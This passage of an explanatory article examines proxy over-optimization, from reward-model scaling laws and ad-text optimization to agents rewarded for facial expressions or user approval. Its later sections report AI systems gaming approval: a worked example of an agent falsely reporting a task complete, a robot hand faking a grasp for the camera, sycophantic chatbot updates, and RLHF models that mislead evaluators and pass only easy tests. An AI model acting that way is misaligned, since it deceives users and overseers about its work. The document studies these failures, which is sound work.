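d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives d = 1.18 for ten answers, 1.90 for a hundred and 3.16 for 60,000. The gold reward followed the curve

gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial benefit per unit of d and β determines how quickly it disappears. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even though the proxy's score keeps rising. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best choice would be about 150 answers, with a gold reward of 1. With ten answers it would be 0.83, and with 60,000 only 0.66. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it successfully to predict those for up to 60,000.

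Bell-curve errors alone can't make the gold reward fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to earn more reward, a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), fitted better.

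Later studies found over-optimization in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of simulated environments, optimizing an imperfect reward beyond some point often lowered the true reward.

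The amount of data used to train the proxy also limits how much optimization can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a simplified model, the largest possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40%. In their experiments, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold reward closely followed the predicted curve. They recommend optimizing harder only as the amount of data grows. The published Mars studies each had fewer than 200 ads, so by this reasoning a model trained on one study's data would justify only light optimization.

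Gao's best-of-n curve and the inverted U that Teixeira and colleagues fitted to smiles and purchase intent are both parabolas. That doesn't mean they have the same cause, because a parabola is the simplest formula for anything that rises and then falls. In Gao's experiment, the decline comes from a proxy that misjudges unusual answers, whereas more smiling could go with lower purchase intent even if smiles were measured perfectly. In both cases, a system that kept raising the proxy would pass the point where the real outcome peaks, and its own score wouldn't show the decline.

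Researchers at Meta have seen something similar in advertising text. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote several versions of an ad, and a scoring model trained on past experiments ranked them. The language model then used the ranking to write better versions, for up to three rounds. A second scoring model, trained on different experiments, served as an independent check.

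| Rounds of rewriting | Gain according to the guiding model | Gain according to the independent model | Equivalent chance of beating the first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 54% |

(The last column converts the independent model's scores.) In the second round, the guiding model's score rose slightly while the independent score fell, as expected from over-optimization. In the third, both fell, so the language model may also have stopped finding improvements. All three rounds still scored higher than the first draft. But the independent model was trained on similar data, and real readers might disagree with both models.

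### Systems that learn from live reactions

In July 2015, the advertising agency M&C Saatchi put up a poster in London that redesigned itself according to people's faces. Bauer Media Outdoor (2015) says a camera recorded whether passers-by looked happy, sad or neutral. The software treated the wording, layout, font and image as "genes". It tried different combinations, kept the features that did well and dropped the weak ones. The poster advertised Bahio, a coffee brand that The Conversation notes was fictitious, so there were no sales to measure. The experiment could show only that a poster can adapt to faces.

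In 2014, Teatreneu, a comedy club in Barcelona, began charging audiences per laugh. The government had raised the tax on theatre tickets from 8% to 21%, and the club's audience had fallen by 30% in a year, according to Euro Weekly News (2014). The club made entry free and used a tablet on the back of each seat to detect laughter. Each laugh cost €0.30, up to a maximum of €24 for 80 laughs.

The club said it earned €6 more per person, and Netimperative reports 35% more spectators. If the 35% is measured from the low point, attendance would have returned to about 95% of its old level. The extra income was real, but the club had no comparison group, and it acknowledged that press coverage had drawn people in, according to Chortle's *The comedy club that charges by the laugh* (2014). The figures therefore don't show whether charging by the laugh would work once the novelty wore off.

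Laughter is also a much better proxy for success at a comedy club than at a shampoo company, because people go to a comedy show to laugh. The price limit removes any financial reason to make a customer laugh more than 80 times. However, customers who pay for each laugh have a reason to suppress their laughter, so the scheme could make its measurements less accurate.

Meta's ad-writing model learned from clicks instead of faces, and its test was far more rigorous. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) started with old ads that differed only in their text. The researchers trained a reward model to prefer the text that had drawn more clicks, then trained a language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. They penalized the language model for moving too far from its earlier style, which limits over-optimization,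 and for length, because it had tended to write too much.

For ten weeks in 2024, they randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained to imitate good ads. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from under 1% to about 13%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. That gave Facebook's software more versions to choose from, so part of the gain may come from its selection rather than from better writing.

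This is good evidence that producing content to raise a measure can raise it among real people, but weaker evidence about sales. Jiang and colleagues call clicks a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. If the share of clickers who bought had fallen from 2% to 1.87%, the extra clicks would have brought no extra purchases.

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at the Chinese search company Baidu whose training reward was closer to the real goal. The model was rewarded for predicted conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers want), with further rewards for accuracy, relevance and variety. Compared with the system already in use, it raised the share of ad views that led to a click and then a conversion by 9.19%. The researchers rewarded variety because models trained this way tend to repeat a few high-scoring phrases, which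 can help at first but bores people over time. Producing content to raise a score can evidently work if the proxy is close to the goal and the developers guard against known shortcuts.

As a different safeguard, Lee and colleagues used the scoring model only to suggest candidates and let real readers decide. In their main test, 5.1 million people received one of 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 refined by AI. The version with the highest predicted score came 43rd. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, and the top six were all AI versions.

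These results somewhat overstate the AI's advantage, because the best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of 10 even if the writers are equally good. In that case, AI would still have taken all six top places about 24% of the time. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human one. Much of the benefit seems to have come from producing many varied emails and testing them on people, which selects emails by actual opens instead of predicted ones. Lee and colleagues did not report purchases.

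Optimizing content for a score can also cause harm that the score doesn't measure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. One model's pitches then won about 56% of contests against those of its untrained version. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. (The paper's abstract pairs this 14% relative increase with a sales gain from a different training method.) With another model and training method, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with almost no gain in sales.

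### Editing ads to raise facial scores

None of these experiments shows how editing an ad to improve viewers' facial reactions affects sales. No randomized test of this appears to have been published, although an advertiser may have run one privately.

Mars has the closest published examples. Salo and colleagues report that the company used ACE to cut a two-minute Extra Gum video to 15 seconds, and that the short version became one of its top 10% of ads. They describe no test against another 15-second version, so the shorter length alone may explain the result. Mars also played the same Twix ad with two soundtracks to 600 people. This comparison isolates the effect of one edit much better, but Best Practice AI's *Mars Inc improves ad performance with computer vision and machine learning* reports only emotional reactions as the outcome.

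Editors could also use software that scores ads without viewers. Realeyes' *Using Attention to Scale Creative Performance and Sales* says that the company's model predicts attention and emotion with 78% accuracy compared with measurements of people, and that Mars reported gains of 3–5% in sales lift. An edit guided by this model can fail if real viewers don't react as predicted or if their reactions don't lead to sales.

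A direct test would be fairly simple. An advertiser could make two versions of an ad, one edited to score higher, and show each to randomly chosen households whose purchases it can track. If 6% of households bought the product after seeing the original and 6.3% after seeing the edited version, the advertiser would need about 100,000 households per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than any facial coding study has used, but a small fraction of the number of people in Meta's email test.

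## Agents trained on people's facial reactions

A learning agent that takes its reward from people's faces has no other measure of its performance unless its designers provide one, whereas an advertiser can reject an ad that has a high facial score. The idea of training agents this way is older than commercial facial coding and began as a proposal for making very powerful AI safe.

### A proposal to make machines value happy faces

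In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison predicted that machines far more intelligent than people would arrive within about a century. He did not want to control them with rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Rules are ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

Hibbard proposed giving the machines values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the finished recognizer, which today would be called a reward model, into much more intelligent machines. These would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. He also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, and suggested that they could value measures such as health and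 wealth.

Hibbard himself warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, such as average happiness. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and it rises to 8.5 if the unhappy person dies. His model for the machine was a mother who values each of her children and gives most of her energy to the one who needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought the proposal would fail. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes his mailing-list objection that a machine that valued happy expressions could meet its goal with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work well until it had the power to replace people. In a later version of the argument, it covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

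Hibbard replied in 2006 that anyone able to build a super-intelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He added that he had moved beyond his idea of hard-wired recognition. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he also accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, which is only a framework for separating a machine's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm.

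Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's reply about smiley faces in his essay *Magical Categories* and was not persuaded. Hibbard is right that a good recognizer could tell a drawing from a person, but deciding which unusual cases should count as happiness is harder. A microscopic smiley face looks unlike an ordinary smile, but so does the smile of someone with a badly burned face, and noticing that a case is unusual doesn't show whether it should count.

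Better recognition also wouldn't stop a machine from drugging people to make them smile, since both the people and their smiles would be real. The problem is worse because a machine's goals are separate from its ability to achieve them. A more intelligent machine may understand that smiling differs from well-being, but if its reward still comes from smiles, it will use that understanding to get more of them.

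No existing agent can drug a population, but the dispute raises a practical question about whether much simpler agents should treat facial expressions as the goal or as evidence about the goal. A cook who watches diners' faces to find out how salty they like their soup is using expressions as evidence. If the cook earns a bonus for every smile, learning card tricks may earn more than improving the soup.

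### Agents that use faces as evidence

In *Face valuing* (2016), Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton trained an agent to choose grips for a simulated hand, a problem they took from prosthetics. In each round, an object appeared on a screen, and the agent had to pick a suitable grip and then move forward to grasp it. A person watching could press a button whenever the agent did something wrong. Each press gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start, while everything else earned 0.

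The researchers compared an agent that received the identity of the object and grip on the screen with one that received only the positions of 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, ten times a second. The second agent learned to estimate from these points how much punishment was likely to follow. The user tended to look neutral or sad at a wrong grip and pleased at a right one, so the agent learned to keep switching grips until it detected an expression that meant "go ahead".

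In the hardest test, every round had a new object, and the agent could choose from five grips. Over 15 rounds, the agent that read the face needed an average of 137.4 button presses, compared with 623.6 for the agent that didn't. With only two grips, the agent that didn't read the face did better, because it could quickly memorize the right answers. It couldn't do this when each object appeared only once, so the large difference in the hardest test mainly reflects that only one agent had useful information.

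The agent used the user's face as evidence and learned from the button what each expression meant. If the user had scowled at every correct grip, the agent could have learned to wait for a scowl. Extra smiles would not have increased its total reward, which could be no higher than zero, a total it could reach by avoiding the button.

The experiment had one well-trained user, whom the researchers asked to be as expressive as possible and to use simple expressions that were easy to repeat. The user did not know which agent was on the screen, which is a useful precaution, but posed faces are easier to read than spontaneous ones.

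In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) tested how much difference such instructions make. They used TAMER, a method in which a person rates an agent's behaviour as it happens. The agent learns to predict the ratings and chooses the actions it expects the person to rate most highly. People tend to give many ratings at first and few later, so the researchers wanted to know whether raters' facial expressions could supply the missing feedback.

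At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training an agent to play a version of Super Mario. They pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some of them that happy and sad expressions would also count as reward, but in fact only the keys trained the agent. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with those of the family or friends training in the same room. The researchers excluded 63 people, mostly because they had misunderstood the task or pressed keys at random, which left 498.

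Visitors who believed that their facial expressions counted moved their mouths more. The leaderboard increased movement further, across almost the whole face. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from a two-second clip of a visitor's face whether the visitor had pressed the good key or the bad one, and tested it on people whose clips were not in the training data.

| Condition | Visitors | Accuracy of the guesses |
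|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Told that their faces would count | 100 | 70% |
| Saw a leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Both | 154 | 78% |

Random guesses were right about half the time. Telling participants that their faces counted raised accuracy by four or five points, so part of what the network detected in those groups was probably posing. Competition added more, even though nobody had asked for expressions. This is encouraging for systems that rely on spontaneous reactions, although a visitor who smiles after overtaking her brother may be reacting to him rather than to Mario.

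Li and colleagues then replaced each keypress in the recorded sessions with the network's prediction, to test whether an agent could have learned from faces alone. With predictions from the first three groups, the agent learned only slightly more than it would have from random feedback. With those from the last group, it reached around 10 points in the game, compared with around 20 when it learned from the real keypresses in the same simplified form. Even this result relied on keypresses, because the network analysed a face only when the person had pressed a key. Without them, an agent would also have to work out which of a person's many expressions were reactions to its behaviour.

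Points were an imperfect measure of success. Agents in all the groups improved at first and then got worse. The researchers noticed that the decline came when visitors began teaching Mario tricks that earned no points, such as picking up a mushroom. These agents may have been doing what their trainers wanted while their scores fell.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoided posed expressions by not telling people that an agent would learn from them. The observers knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions. The researchers also designed the task so that they would know what the observers wanted. Seventeen observers, mostly computer science students, each started with $12 in poker chips and paid to lease a simulated taxi, which drove itself around a grid. They earned $6 for each passenger it picked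 up and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock or $5 when it hit a parked car.

During these sessions, the taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and did not learn. The researchers could therefore match each reaction to an event with a known dollar value and train a neural network to estimate that value from face and head movements.

Six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst by watching recordings of the observers beside a disguised version of the game. Five did better than chance on average, but only one by a convincing margin. The trained network also beat chance when tested on new recordings of people who appeared in its training data.

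The way the agent then uses the network is the main difference from a reward for smiling. It considers every possible ranking of passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities after each reaction:

new probability of a ranking ∝ old probability × how well the ranking fits the reaction and the event

Suppose the agent initially assigns equal probability to parked cars being good or bad, and a frown is three times as likely after a bad event as after a good one. If a person frowns when the taxi hits a parked car, the probability that parked cars are bad rises from 50% to 75%. A second, independent frown raises it to 90%. The agent then drives in the way that should bring the highest reward under the most likely ranking. It gets no reward for the reactions themselves, so it has no incentive to make people look more cheerful, but misleading reactions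 could still cause it to misjudge the task.

Cui and colleagues tried this live with ten friends, who took part at home during the COVID-19 pandemic and were not paid. In nine sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by driving at random. In seven, the agent came to favour a ranking that led to the best behaviour. The researchers also applied the network to people watching a robot arm sort cans for recycling, a task it had not been trained on. When they averaged its scores over all the observers, its ranking of eight arm movements correlated at 0.70 with the correct one. Both tests are small, but they suggest that some of what the network learned was not specific to taxis.

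Smiles were common in the observers' reactions, but they did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events. Frowns were more informative about bad events, and nods about good ones. A taxi rewarded for every smile would therefore have learned little about driving. Cui and colleagues say this finding contradicts earlier studies that treated smiles as positive feedback, including Veeriah's and Li's. That is a little unfair to those two studies, because both systems learned what expressions meant from button presses.

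Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 also looked much alike. An agent trained on faces may learn that an event is bad but not how bad, which matters if it has to choose between a likely scratch and an unlikely crash. The observers had money at stake and nothing else to look at, unlike someone at home with a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Agents rewarded for the expression itself

In 2018, Natasha Jaques and colleagues, including Rosalind Picard, made positive facial expressions the target for Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures. They recorded the faces of a small group of viewers looking at its sketches. They then trained a second model to predict which sketches would elicit positive expressions, and used it to steer Sketch RNN towards such sketches. In separate evaluations, people rated the new sketches higher and showed more positive expressions when looking at them.

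The ratings are important because they were not used to train the network. If viewers' expressions had improved but the ratings had not, the network might have learned to make drawings so bad that people laughed at them. Still, a small sketch is mostly meant to please viewers, so the proxy and the goal were close from the start. They are also close for robots that tell jokes. Li and colleagues describe two projects in which a robot adapted its humour using a reward that its designers calculated from the audience's laughter and smiles.

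They also describe a robot that played chess with children and chose between ways of being supportive. Its reward was the change in a child's estimated valence from before its response to after it. The robot therefore earned no reward just because a child was already cheerful, but such a reward could lead a more capable agent to upset a child first and then cheer her up. The chess robot's learning method evaluated each response separately, so it could not plan such a sequence.

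Hume AI, which sells the expression scores described earlier, says it trained its commercial voice assistant, EVI, on people's reactions to optimize for positive expressions such as happiness and satisfaction. A voice assistant does a wider range of jobs than a sketching program, and many of them have results that a customer's voice doesn't reveal. A customer who has just received a refund and one whom the assistant has warmly talked out of asking for one may sound equally satisfied at the end of the call, and only the refund records would distinguish them.

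### A robot tutor that learned from children's faces

Teaching is a better test than sketching because a lesson can be fun without teaching anything, and researchers can measure both enjoyment and learning. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues) describes the closest experiment to such a test. It used Affectiva's software, which is also used to score ads.

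The tutor was Tega, a furry, brightly coloured robot about the size of a teddy bear. Over two months, 34 children aged three to five in three Boston-area preschool classrooms played a Spanish vocabulary game with it. A cartoon toucan on a tablet taught the words as part of a story about a trip to Spain. The robot played as a fellow learner, gave hints and encouragement, and showed an emotional reaction after each task. A phone next to the robot ran the facial coding software.

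For half the children, the robot learned which emotional reactions to give. Its reward was

reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

Valence ran from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100, so the reward could be anything from 0 to 100. The name "engagement" is misleading because Affectiva's measure reflects how expressive the face is, not whether the child is attending to a lesson. The next table uses invented readings to show which readings produce the highest rewards.

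| Child's face | Valence | Engagement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, concentrating on the tablet | 0 | 10 | 26 |
| Slight smile | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| Strong frown | −60 | 90 | 62 |
| Laughing | 90 | 90 | 92 |

The robot would have received a larger reward when a child frowned hard than when a child smiled slightly, and the smallest reward when a child was lost in thought. The system tracked whether the child's last answer was right and whether the child had touched the tablet in the previous five seconds, but it used this information only to distinguish situations, not to calculate the reward. *Learning A Second Language with a Socially Assistive Robot*, by Kory Westlund, Gordon and colleagues, described an earlier plan for the study in which the reward would also include right answers and time on task.

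The robot distinguished 24 situations and had seven possible responses. For instance, it could look excited and say "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", yawn and say that it was tired, or do nothing. For each pair of situation and response, it kept an estimate of future reward, which it adjusted after every attempt. If its estimate for laughing after a wrong answer was 40 and the outcome was worth 60, it would raise the estimate to 50 in the first session, but only to 42 in the last, when its learning rate was lower. It chose a response at random 75% of the time in the first session and 25% of the time from the third session on.

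The other children played with a robot that kept its starting rules throughout. Under these rules, the robot mostly mirrored the child's mood and tended to look negative when the child was wrong or had stopped playing.

#### The children's mood

The comparison included only 18 of the 34 children, nine in each group. It excluded seven who had completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken directions. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points in the group whose robot learned and fell by 18 points in the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

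Each of these changes has a standard error of 6 points, so the rise of 7 could easily be chance, while the fall of 18 probably is not. The learning robot seems more likely to have kept the children from tiring of the game than to have made them more cheerful. Valence did not differ significantly between the groups in the last session taken alone.

Engagement made up 60% of the weight in the reward, but the robot hardly influenced it. When the researchers compared children's faces in the ten seconds before and after each of the robot's movements, engagement changed significantly only after a yawn, when it fell. Valence rose after a yawn, a nod, or an interested lean forward, and dropped sharply when the robot looked sad. After seeing these results, Gordon and colleagues predicted that learning would affect only valence, and compared the groups on that measure. They did not report whether the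 total reward, which the robot was trying to increase, rose more in one group than in the other.

It is also uncertain how much the robot had learned about each child, because its estimates were still changing after seven short sessions. Gordon and colleagues take the large differences between children's estimates as a sign of personalization, but estimates based on a few random trials would differ even if all the children had the same tastes. The random trials could also have helped by themselves. If the other robot always followed its fixed rules, it was more predictable, and children may have preferred variety. A third group, with a robot that responded entirely at random, would have tested this.

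The software never detected a lasting negative mood in any child, so the robot never learned how to respond to one. The children may never have been unhappy for long. But people often smile when they are frustrated, as the experiment with the rigged web form showed, and a robot that relied on valence would have missed a frustrated child who smiled.

#### The children's Spanish

Before and after the lessons, the children took a vocabulary test in which they heard a word and chose one of four pictures. They learned at least some of the words, most often the ones that the game repeated most, such as those for "blue", "monkey" and "clean". The published results combine all the children and do not compare the two groups, so they neither support nor contradict Kory Westlund and colleagues' prediction that children with the personalized robot would learn more.

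The study found that a robot rewarded for children's facial expressions can affect them, but it did not test whether this helps children learn. It could hardly have done so with nine children in each group, because only a very large effect, of about 1.4 standard deviations, would have had an 80% chance of being detected.

#### A later robot with learning in its reward

The same laboratory changed the reward in a larger study, *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, by Park, Grover and colleagues. The study included 67 children aged four to six who were learning English or growing up bilingual. In two of the three groups, Tega told each child a story from a picture book and asked questions about it, and the child then retold the story. For one of these groups, the robot learned to choose stories with suitable vocabulary and grammar, while the other heard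 a fixed series of stories. The third group had no robot.

Half of the reward was for engagement and half for learning. To score engagement, the researchers ranked the child's facial expressiveness from 1 to 4, relative to that child's own range in the first session. If the child answered the robot's question, the engagement score was 25 times this rank, from 25 for the blankest face to 100 for the liveliest. If the child did not answer, they subtracted 5 from the rank before multiplying by 25, so the score ran from −100 for the blankest face to −25 for the liveliest. A robot therefore could not score well on engagement by entertaining children who never answered.

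The learning half of the reward was based on the child's retelling: 100 points if the child reused a phrase that had both a new word and grammar at or above the child's level, and −100 if nothing in the retelling matched the story. Overall, the robot would earn 62.5 points from a quiet child who answered and reused such a phrase, but 0 from a lively child who answered and repeated nothing.

The researchers tested the children on 25 difficult words from the stories. With four pictures to choose from, guessing gives an error rate of 75%.

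| Group | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 79% | 75% |
| Robot with a fixed series of stories | 75% | 61% |
| Robot that learned which stories to choose | 74% | 51% |

The children whose robot adapted to them ended up knowing about two or three more of the words than those who heard the fixed series. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028) and fairly large (0.69 standard deviations). The children with the adaptive robot also leaned towards it more often, and their skin showed more of the electrical activity that goes with arousal.

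This is a much better result for education than a change in valence, but the children's facial reactions may have contributed little to it. The robot chose how difficult the stories should be, and it had direct information about which words and grammar each child had picked up. A robot rewarded only for the retellings might have done just as well. Or it might have chosen stories so hard that the children lost interest, which Park and colleagues included engagement in the reward to prevent.

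Comparing three versions of the same robot would settle the question. One would be rewarded for children's expressions, one for their learning, and one for both, and every child would take a vocabulary test at the end. Each version would need about 34 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Park and colleagues found.

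## Agents that learn to win approval instead of finishing the task

Companies that train chatbots on users' reactions mostly collect clicks rather than facial expressions. A user clicks a thumbs-up or a heart beneath an answer, and the developer turns the click into a reward. A click is deliberate, so its meaning is clearer than a smile's. But users still react to what they can see, which may be quite different from what the agent has done.

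### How approval comes apart from success

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to copy 200 invoices into a spreadsheet, and 12 of them are too blurry to read. The agent copies the other 188 and writes a short report. The person reads the report, glances at the first few rows and clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The click becomes a reward of +1 or −1, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before getting a +1.

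Over thousands of similar tasks, the agent produces many kinds of report. Some list the unreadable invoices, some say that everything is finished, and some add a friendly remark. The kind that draws the most approval becomes more common. Let c be the share of people who check the work closely enough to notice the gap. If they click thumbs-down and everyone else clicks thumbs-up, the average reward for falsely reporting that the job is finished is

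(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

Suppose an honest report receives an average reward of 0.5, because bad news disappoints some people. If one person in ten checks, the false report averages 0.8, so training favours it. Training favours the honest report only if more than a quarter of people check. A charming or reassuring tone can also raise the reward without any change to the spreadsheet.

An agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone. It might leave out the blurred invoices by accident the first time, and training would reinforce the omission because of the click that followed.

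Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind found an early example in 2017. They trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. Without any concept of a viewer or of fooling one, a robot hand being trained to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp on a flat screen.

As with ads, the reaction comes before the outcome. A viewer can smile at a shampoo ad days before she next buys shampoo, and a user can approve an agent's spreadsheet weeks before an accountant finds the gap in it.

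But agents differ from ads in ways that make the problem worse. An ad is finished before the public sees it, and most viewers see the same few versions, whereas an agent can adapt its words to each person and try again in every conversation. Advertisers also learn about sales from shops. Someone who delegates a task often learns whether it succeeded from the agent's own report, so the agent can influence both the person's reaction and the evidence behind it.

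### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, to any of its messages, but only about one message in a thousand gets one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. If the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up clicks, the figure was 5%.

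They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which messages would get a heart. It had a ROC AUC of 0.85 on new conversations. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. That is far better than any published prediction of sales from faces. However, the model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

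Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
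| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the higher one (about 19% to 37%). These intervals are based on the assumption that messages are independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The real uncertainty is therefore greater, and the smaller rise could be chance.

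The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also tended to end conversations. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight replied with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

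The habit came about because satisfied users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In the training data, the end of a pleasant conversation led to both the goodbye and the heart. The chatbot learned to say goodbye whether or not a pleasant conversation was ending, which is an example of causal Goodhart.

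But the goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. The share of messages with "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of these messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone.

It is harder to say whether the warmer tone was a fault. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be much of what people want. But the helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on paid raters' preferences, fell by about 5% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. The paper's introduction says that training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall.

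### Why OpenAI withdrew an update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

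OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an answer correcting a user's mistake scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and predicted approval has a weight of 0.1, the correction scores higher overall, 7.6 to 6.3. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.4.

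The company called this explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the clicks and comparing the results, which OpenAI would have to do to measure how much the clicks contributed.

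OpenAI had only weak warning signs before launch. Its automatic tests of mathematics, coding and conversation generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

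The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A more agreeable model could easily score better on these measures. An advertiser would have the same problem if they edited an ad to draw more smiles and then tested the edit by counting another panel's smiles, since the second count could show whether the first result was luck but not whether smiles were the right thing to count.

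### More convincing but no more correct

Approval and success are easiest to compare on tasks where each question has a known answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on two such tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a model on people's judgments.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They gave 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens). At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read only about a fifth of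 a passage in that time, so the model's argument mattered a great deal.

In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. A trial had shown that they wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, and that these were simple. The researchers therefore imitated human approval with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. To count as correct, a program had to pass the full set, which had 34 tests on average.

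Training raised the rate at which evaluators approved the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The next table shows how often evaluators misjudged the work, and how often they accepted it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before and after training | Wrong work accepted, before and after training |
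|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on similar arguments | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
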